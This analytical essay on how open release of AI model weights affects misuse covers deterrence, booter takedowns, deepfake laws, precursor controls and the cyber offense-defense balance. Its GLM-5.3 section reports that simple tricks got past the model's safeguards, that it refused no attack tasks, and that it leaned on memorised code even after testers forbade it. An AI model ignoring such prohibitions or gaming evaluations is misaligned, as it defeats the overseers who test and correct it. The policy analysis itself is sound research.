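Many teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates might not do it if they expected to get caught, or if it took a weekend instead of a minute. Open release can lower both the risk of getting caught and the effort required, and so raise the malicious fraction of users, m. It does not change the sentence for a crime or stop a victim from going to the police. How far m rises therefore depends on which of these factors matter most to potential offenders.

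### What deters people

Deterrence is the prevention of crime through fear of getting caught and punished. In the simplest version of the theory, a person compares the gain from a crime, G, with the cost of the punishment, S, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, p. The person commits the crime if

**G > pS**

According to this formula, doubling the sentence deters as many people as doubling the chance of getting caught. Real offenders don't seem to behave that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in his 2013 essay "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century". *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice, summarizes his main finding that the certainty of getting caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin later refined this in *Deterrence*, saying that the certainty of apprehension deters and the severity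 of the punishment matters less. One likely reason is that a prison sentence is far off and many offenders don't know how long it would be, while an arrest is easy to imagine.

Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of p, the probability of being caught. If police catch twice as many offenders but nobody hears about it, the increase deters nobody.

One way to raise that estimate is focused deterrence, in which police warn known offenders directly. They might call in the members of a violent gang and tell them that the next shooting will bring police attention to the whole group, while social services offer help to anyone who wants to leave. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) combined 50 controlled evaluations and found 23% less crime in the groups that received such programmes than in comparison groups. Nine of the evaluations were randomised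 trials, which are better at ruling out other causes. An earlier review, *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control*, had none among its 24 evaluations. The reduction in the nine randomised trials was 16%, which is probably the safer figure, though some of it may come from the help instead of the threat.

### Attacks for hire

The best evidence about deterrence online comes from booters, websites that knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need no technical skill. Many are teenagers who want to throw an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly believe the service is legal. In these respects they are more like the young people who make sexual deepfakes than like professional hackers.

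Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks that booters unknowingly sent through decoy machines. They modelled the weekly total from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for its upward trend and for school holidays, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. Each followed a police action, a court case or the closure of a market. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used a similar method to study two later waves of website seizures.

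| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
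| Seizure of 15 web addresses and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

Collier and colleagues found the drops first, then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, whose citizens have little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, presumably in revenge. The 2022 figure is an upper limit because Vu and colleagues note that attacks often decline around Christmas.

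Court cases had no consistent effect. A British court gave the operator of one booter 24 months' detention in 2017, and attacks did not fall noticeably. The 40% drop in October 2018 followed a sentence of home confinement, community service and a large compensation order. This pattern fits Nagin's conclusion about severity, but there are only two cases, and other police actions took place around the time of the second.

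Many seized booter sites also came back quickly. According to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), one site seized in December 2018 was back among the million most visited websites three days later, under an address registered six months before. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day. But the returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, and 23 of the 48 services never reopened. Attacks recovered largely because new, smaller booters appeared.

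Advertising is a better test of deterrence alone than a seizure, which takes away the tool as well as frightening its users. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for adverts that told people in Britain who searched Google for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues used attacks on British targets as a guide to British attackers, since players tend to attack others in their own country. Attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States before the campaign. During it, they stopped rising in Britain but rose faster in the United States. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but Vu and colleagues report that the effect vanished soon after they stopped and that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

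Warnings seem to work best before people commit themselves. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from NSCR, a Dutch research institute, describes an experiment in which banners with a deterrent message halved visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) tested a warning shown after people had broken into a computer. Its two experiments used 86 and 502 computers set up for hackers to break into, some of which showed intruders the warning. Across 4,826 break-ins, the warning shortened visits but did not make intruders leave at once or break in less often.

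### Getting caught with a downloaded model

A person who plans a crime with a hosted model could get caught in two ways. The provider might notice the planning, or the police might investigate after someone has been hurt. If the chances are p₁ and p₂ and are independent, the overall chance is

**p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)**

Running an open-weight model privately removes p₁ but leaves p₂ unchanged. Suppose p₁ is 10%. For a fraud with a p₂ of 5%, switching to a privately run model lowers the overall chance of being caught from 14.5% to 5%. For a violent crime that police solve half the time, it lowers the chance only from 55% to 50%. For a sexual image that someone makes and never shows to anyone, p₂ is close to zero, so the chance falls from about 10% to almost zero.

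These invented numbers probably exaggerate how much deterrence is lost, because a provider that catches a fraudster usually just closes the account. The loss is more serious for child sexual abuse material, because American companies must report it when they find it on their services, and a report can lead to an arrest.

Private use also makes focused deterrence harder, because police need to know whom to warn. After someone leaked the customer database of a booter called LizardStresser, British police arrested six customers and visited about 50 others who had registered. A downloaded model has no such database. A publisher can require people to log in and give their names before downloading, as Meta did with its Llama models, but anyone who has a copy can repost it without that requirement.

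Police can still make the market for ready-made tools feel unsafe. Around the time of the 2022 seizures, the NCA ran fake booter sites where visitors could register, only to learn that they had been dealing with the police. The sites had about 7,000 visits in two months, and forum users began to warn each other about traps. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest in these discussions than in those from five years earlier. Fake nudification sites could have a similar effect on people looking for a website to make the images, though not on those who already run a model at home.

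### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Recent laws have criminalized more conduct involving sexual deepfakes. In 2024 South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch them, punishable by up to three years in prison. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for publishing them, or three if the image shows a child. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint. In early 2026 Britain made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The British law comes closest to covering private use of an open model, but police will seldom learn of an image that stays on its maker's computer.

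In two American prosecutions, AI-made sexual images came to light because someone sent them to other people. Prosecutors allege that a Wisconsin man used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The case began after he allegedly sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material that shows no real child, and the government appealed. In 2026 an Ohio man who had harassed women with AI-made sexual images became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act.

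There is little evidence that the laws have reduced the number of people who make such images. South Korean police recorded about 1,550 deepfake cases in the year from November 2024, compared with about 1,200 in 2024. The stricter law may have failed to deter people, or it may have encouraged more victims to come forward and police to look harder.

Suppliers have reacted more visibly. In April 2024, days after the British government announced that it would criminalise making sexual deepfakes, two of the largest websites for them blocked visitors from Britain. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned variants made to depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. A website operator has more to fear than a person with a laptop, because the site has a public address and needs a host and a way to take payments.

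But many of the banned variants soon reappeared. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about one in seven of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted.

### People whom punishment does not deter

The threat of prison does not deter someone who expects to die in an attack. This is one reason the evidence about teenagers and booters is little reassurance about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. But even a suicidal attacker may fear failure, and one who expects the police to intervene during the preparations has a reason to give up or choose a simpler plan. For such a person, p₁ is the only part of the formula that matters, and private use of a model lowers it.

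Hackers who work for a government are also largely beyond the reach of foreign courts. In 2018 the United States indicted 12 Russian military intelligence officers, some of them from the unit that security researchers call APT28. The officers have little to fear from an American court as long as they stay in Russia, and APT28 was apparently behind the LAMEHUG malware in 2025. Other governments can threaten the state itself with sanctions or retaliation, but the publisher of a model has no part in that.

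Even in such countries, ordinary criminals have some fear of the authorities. The PaperCut attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, had put Russia on the list of countries to avoid. Russian-speaking gangs have long spared targets at home, most likely because the authorities then tend to leave them alone. If that was the reason here, the attacker feared the Russian police but not the police in most of the victims' countries.

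### Effort and displacement

Situational crime prevention means trying to make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without changing anyone's character, for example by fitting steering locks to cars or putting screens in front of bank clerks. The standard objection is that a thief who can't steal one car will steal another, which is called displacement. If offenders always switched, these measures would only move crime around.

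In practice they often don't switch. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the comparisons, and signs that crime also fell near the protected target in 27%. Convenience can matter a lot even when people seem desperate. In England and Wales, the number of suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975 as suppliers replaced poisonous household gas with a safer kind, and few people appear to have turned to other methods.

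Booter customers were similarly easy to deter. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest may have gone to other booters. vDOS probably still had enough customers to stay profitable until the police arrested its operators.

Displacement is likely to be a bigger problem for software than for burglary. A burglar who moves to another town has to travel further and learn new streets, but someone whose model refuses a request can try another model within minutes. Switching is easier because several developers publish models of similar ability.

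### Controls on drug and bomb ingredients

Chemical controls are a useful comparison because most buyers of cold medicine or fertiliser, like most users of open models, are harmless. Methamphetamine producers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which many cold medicines contain. In 1995 the US government disrupted the supply to illegal producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions related to the drug fell by half. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had almost returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

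The study found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, even during the disruption. A control can therefore succeed against its target while doing little about other harm that people blame on that tool or substance.

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 37 interventions to control drug precursors and judges 14 effective. Closing a company that supplied illegal producers worked in both cases. Half of the 10 controls on wholesale trade worked, but only 7 of the 25 controls on shops did. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) studies shop controls by comparing US states that limited sales of cold medicine at different times.

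| Control | Main effect | How long it lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of US methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | 50% fewer hospital admissions | Up to 18 months | Dobkin and Nicosia |
| US limits on cold-medicine sales, 2004–2006 | 36% fewer illegal laboratories, but no detectable change in drug use | No recovery in the number of laboratories in the first year | Dobkin and colleagues |
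| US rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, 2006 | 32% fewer people using cocaine in a year | At least 7 years | Giommoni and colleagues |
| Closure of a Mexican supplier of methamphetamine ingredients, 2007 | 35% fewer Americans using methamphetamine in a year | Partial recovery after about 6 years | Giommoni and colleagues |

The cocaine result is surprisingly large, and Giommoni and colleagues want to see it confirmed in other countries. They think the successful controls removed a critical ingredient that producers could not easily replace. The limits on cold medicine mainly hurt small laboratories, and Mexican producers made up the difference. One study in the review estimates that imports cancelled 62–83% of the price rise that the limits would otherwise have caused.

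In most of the 35 states that passed such laws, harmless buyers also had to show identification, accept a cap on their purchases, and often sign a logbook. Dobkin and colleagues acknowledge this burden but did not measure it, so nobody can tell from their study whether closing a third of the laboratories justified it. The laboratories were dangerous and polluting, so closing them did some good even though drug use stayed the same.

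The evidence on bomb ingredients is weaker. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a National Academies report by an American expert committee, found preliminary signs that European controls had reduced the amount of these chemicals on sale and helped police investigate suspicious incidents, at some cost to industry and users. It does not estimate how many attacks the controls prevented. According to a summary of a later proposal by the Council of the European Union and European Parliament, attackers had still used such chemicals in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU since the controls began. The EU tightened its rules in 2019, and the European Commission was still evaluating them in 2025.

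The National Academies committee also reports that when the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and went on causing as much damage as before. The committee therefore recommended controlling many chemicals together, and warned that even a perfect control on explosives could lead terrorists to use knives, guns or vehicles.

A drug producer uses up ephedrine and has to buy more, so a break in supply soon disrupts production, whereas a downloaded model never runs out. The equivalent of a wholesale control is a decision by one of the few developers of advanced models to withhold the weights or to remove a dangerous capability before release. After release, restrictions on websites that offer the model resemble the limits on cold medicine, because other suppliers can replace the lost supply.

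### Small obstacles in a model's safeguards

A refusal is a small obstacle, and its value depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 90,000 casual offenders use a model for fraud and each cause $1,000 of losses a year, while 10,000 determined offenders each cause $40,000. Total losses are $490 million a year. If the model's refusals stop 80% of the casual offenders and 5% of the determined ones, they stop 72,500 people, nearly three-quarters of the total. But they prevent only $92 million of losses, or about 19%, because most of the determined offenders, who cause most of the losses, get around the refusals.

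Casual offenders seem to do most of the harm in sexual deepfakes made by teenagers, so the same obstacle could prevent most of that harm. Some people may also not know that what they are asking for is a crime, and they can learn this from a refusal. The obstacle would do little to stop someone as determined as the PaperCut attacker.

With ready-made uncensored variants, people can get round a refusal by finding and downloading a different model instead of doing the technical work themselves. If half of the people the refusals would have stopped find such a variant, the refusals prevent $46 million of losses instead of $92 million. The real proportion is unknown, but it is probably higher for fraudsters, who trade tips on forums, than for teenagers, who mostly hear about deepfake tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

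This suggests that obstacles could be more useful in those places than in the weights. Between April and August 2024, the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search engines. App stores and search engines could make nudification tools equally hard to find. This might keep a curious 15-year-old from finding them, though a determined offender would still know where to look.

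Obstacles also take up harmless users' time, and the total loss grows with the number of users. Suppose that 100 million harmless users each lose one minute a year to mistaken refusals. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the cost is about $33 million, which is less than the $46 million of losses prevented. With 200 million such users, the cost would be about $67 million, and the refusals would do more harm than good even though they stopped the same offenders. A larger benign majority can therefore be a reason to make safeguards less intrusive, but it does not make them better at stopping crime.

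## Whether many defenders offset few attackers

Threats of arrest and small obstacles can discourage people from misusing a model, while defensive use protects potential victims. Defensive use is the most direct way for benign users to reduce the harm that others do. But an open release gives attackers the same model, so the release's effect on harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it and on whether extra defenders make any difference.

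### When sharing knowledge helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) took up this question after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then make the flaw public. They argued that attackers will find out anyway, and that defenders can't prepare for something they aren't allowed to study.

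Shevlane and Dafoe think that, for software flaws, many defenders often do offset a few attackers. A company can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, and they had a point, since locks can't be fixed remotely.

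Defenders therefore need three things to be true before a shared tool helps them much:

- A fix for the weakness exists.
- They find the weakness before attackers use it.
- The fix reaches the people at risk in time.

A failure at one stage limits what success at the others can achieve. If defenders can fix 90% of flaws, find 80% of those before attackers do, and get the fix to 70% of potential victims in time, they prevent about half of the harm. Finding every fixable flaw first would raise that only to 63%.

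The release also has to give people something they would not otherwise have. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. For model weights, these are people who can run a capable model but can't afford to train one. They include many criminals and the security staff of small organisations. Large technology companies are mostly outside this zone, although they do much of the work of defending everyone else.

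Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That reason applies less to hacking, so cybersecurity is the most favourable case for defensive use.

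### Why more searching can help attackers first

Suppose a new model makes everyone better at finding software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, used a simple model to work out who gains. A program has F flaws, of which attackers find a and defenders find d, each at random. Defenders fix whatever they find. The chance that they have also found any particular flaw the attackers know about is d/F, so

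**Flaws that only attackers know = a(1 − d/F)**

The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws attackers find | Known only to attackers if defenders find as many | Known only to attackers if defenders find four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 25 | 19 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

When both sides search equally well, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, defenders find so many that attackers struggle to find one the defenders missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful when complete as when half built.

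The last column supports Saxe's argument that defenders will win because they far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. But the defenders' success depends on how many different flaws they find, which doesn't grow in proportion to their number. If each defender independently finds a random 10% of the flaws, ten defenders together miss 35% of them and 50 miss only 0.5%, so even a million more could find at most another 0.5%.

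If all the defenders use the same model, they may keep finding the same flaws and never get close to finding every flaw. But attackers using that model would tend to find the same flaws too, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours defence.

Their model doesn't account for the new flaws that programmers constantly add, or for the harm a flaw can still do after defenders know about it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated searching for flaws ambiguous. They expect a decisive advantage for defenders only if the tools find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

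History doesn't settle the matter either. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued, partly from a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure this balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight.

### The release of GLM-5.3

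In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained to find software flaws by practising in controlled environments. It held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Only selected security partners had access during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

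Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and the requirement has no end date.

Two weeks is a short time for the partners to find flaws and for anyone to fix them, since writing the fixes alone can take weeks. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but downloaded copies include only the training.

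Several outside groups then tested GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment of 17 September, quoted by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. In Fasano and colleagues' own tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

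They also report that the simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this contrast. Still, in separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. One success in several tries is a lenient standard for real attacks, because each failed attempt on a live network gives defenders a chance to notice.

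Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no competing product, reached a similar view of the trend. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the firm reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It would not have memorised a company's unpublished software, so it may be less useful for checking that software than its test scores suggest. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorised code after the testers had forbidden it, so a security team has reason to hesitate before giving such a model free access to its network.

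### The patch gap

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive it, and this delay is called the patch gap. Attackers used to need considerable skill and time to work backwards from a fix, so few tried.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI on the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. They gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and it built a working attack on all six. If a Firefox user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on that person's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

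The result has limits. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation and early experiments, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to repeat some of that work. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

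They also used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, and none of those companies, including Z.ai, blocked the work. So the attacks didn't require a private copy of the model. Open weights would matter if the hosts became stricter, because an attacker could still run the model on their own hardware.

Firefox has about 200 million users, but their number does not protect them. Suppose that a fix becomes public a week before the update containing it, and that half of the remaining users install the update on each day after its release. An attacker who needs three weeks to build an exploit will find about 12,000 people still exposed. An attacker who needs two days will find all 200 million exposed, including the most careful, because the update is not out yet. The timings and installation rate are invented, but they show how much users' exposure depends on how quickly an attacker can build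 an exploit.

People often say that an attacker needs only one unpatched machine while defenders must protect all of them. This is true for a single company whose computers are connected. If it has 500 computers and each has a 99% chance of being up to date, the chance that at least one is out of date is over 99%, and one may be enough for an attacker to get inside.

The saying is too pessimistic about total losses across many separate victims. Cutting the share of exposed organisations from 10% to 1% prevents about nine-tenths of the break-ins, even though some attackers still succeed. But automation makes the remaining 1% easier to find. The PaperCut attacker reached hundreds of organisations that had not yet patched a known flaw.

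Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, and delivering them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but that may be too slow when an exploit takes a day or two to develop. Mozilla could also run the same test on its own fixes and release the dangerous ones sooner. A few people at Mozilla can make these changes for all 200 million users, most of whom won't know about them.

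### What defenders have achieved so far

The largest reported defensive effort used a closed model. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

Finding a flaw is only one of the three conditions. The benefit depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws the software's makers fixed, how many users installed the fixes, and how many of the flaws attackers would have found. If the software contained 12,000 flaws, Glasswing may have left attackers with few to find, but if the software contained 200,000, they still have many.

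Z.ai has a similar record on a smaller scale. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them serious. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the flaws affected 269 projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It called the release an "open shield", but it had compiled the list before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and it can scan projects without publishing weights.

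The best evidence for open weights is still the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, when the company's staff used GLM-5.2 because hosted models would not help. They needed no one's approval to use it, which matters in an emergency.

October's emergency over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows how the three conditions can interact. Researchers had used hosted models to help find two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. News of them leaked before the fixes were ready, and PHP's maintainers rushed the fixes out on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

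Defenders had found these flaws first, and a fix existed. The danger was how long the fix would take to reach millions of websites. Only PHP's maintainers, hosting companies and site administrators could shorten that time.

| Case | Access to the model | Defensive result | What open weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Closed, for selected defenders | More than 10,000 flaws found | Nothing |
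| Z.ai's own searches | The developer itself | More than 2,400 flaws found | Nothing essential |
| Hugging Face | Open weights, run privately | Analysis of an intrusion | Immediate help, with no data leaving the company |
| PHP2Shell | Hosted | Two critical flaws fixed | Nothing known |
| Epoch AI's Firefox study | Open-weight model, through hosting companies | One unpublished flaw fixed | Perhaps a model that did not refuse |

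On this record, restricted access has produced far more defence than open release. The comparison is somewhat unfair to open models, because Anthropic and Z.ai have reason to publicise their totals, while a programmer who downloads a model and fixes a bug does not. GLM-5.3's weights had also been public for only about three months by the end of November. Even if private users have found thousands of flaws, only those that a hosted model could not have found would count as a benefit of open weights.

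Restricted access also gave defenders time. AISI measured a delay of several months between closed models and open ones with similar hacking skills, and Glasswing's participants used part of such a delay. A Lawfare column calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. That advice is sound, but governments and companies need time to tighten security, so delay is useful even if criminals eventually get an equivalent model.

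### Harms without a patch

Fraud and sexual deepfakes exploit people's reactions, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. Employees could stop trusting voices, but then they would also distrust real calls from their boss. Software that detects fake voices would need to monitor private conversations and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

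Attackers can also use a detector to find content that evades it. In 2019, researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and used their own detector to remove the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. This is a reason to keep a good detector private, since openly releasing it can help attackers.

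Detecting a sexual deepfake solves only part of the problem, because the picture can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Takedown is a more useful defence. A platform can remove the image within the 48 hours that American law allows and store a digital fingerprint of it to block later copies. This helps most when an image would otherwise circulate for years, and much less when a boy sends one to 30 classmates in a private chat, since they have all seen it before anyone complains.

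The platform's staff and software provide this protection, so another million people using an image model to design posters would not speed up takedowns. Classmates who report the picture help, but they can report it whether or not they have used an image model.

Biological attacks are even harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses resist vaccination and that there is still no vaccine for HIV. Knowing how to make a pathogen protects people only if someone can turn that knowledge into a treatment quickly enough, and even a good vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a browser update.

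Public health laboratories can test patients and sewage for unusual pathogens and warn of an outbreak before hospitals fill up. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier lets the response begin with one-sixteenth as many infections. An open model might help a laboratory that can't send patient records to an outside company. But there are few such laboratories, and they depend more on staff, samples and equipment than on how many people have downloaded a model.

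### Where extra benign users add protection

Extra users add protection when each defends something that nobody else is defending. The best example is a small organisation with its own software, which no outside researcher has reason to check. If 100,000 such organisations each expected to lose $2,000 a year to hackers, and each halved this loss by using an open model to find and fix flaws in its software, together they would avert $100 million a year. Twice as many organisations would avert twice as much, because they don't duplicate one another's work.

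In widely used software such as Firefox or PHP, by contrast, the first skilled teams may find most of the vulnerabilities a model can find, and one fix protects everybody, so later searchers add little. Users who do no security work add no protection in either case.

| Harm | Main defence | Who provides it | What more benign users of the model add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on widely used software | Fixes and fast updates | Maintainers, researchers and large companies | Little after the first skilled teams |
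| Attacks on an organisation's own software | Checks and repairs | The organisation itself | Protection for each one that does the work |
| Fraud | Blocked payments and better identity checks | Banks, employers and telephone companies | Almost none |
| Sexual deepfakes | Takedown and blocking of copies | Platforms and schools | None |
| Biological attack | Surveillance, vaccines and treatments | Laboratories, manufacturers and health agencies | None beyond a small number of specialists |

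Small organisations therefore provide the strongest case for wide access, but they tend to have the least time and expertise to use it. A school that needs weeks to install an update for its printer software is unlikely to search its own code for flaws. It would probably gain more from a supplier that scans the code and installs the repairs automatically. That supplier could use either an open or a hosted model.
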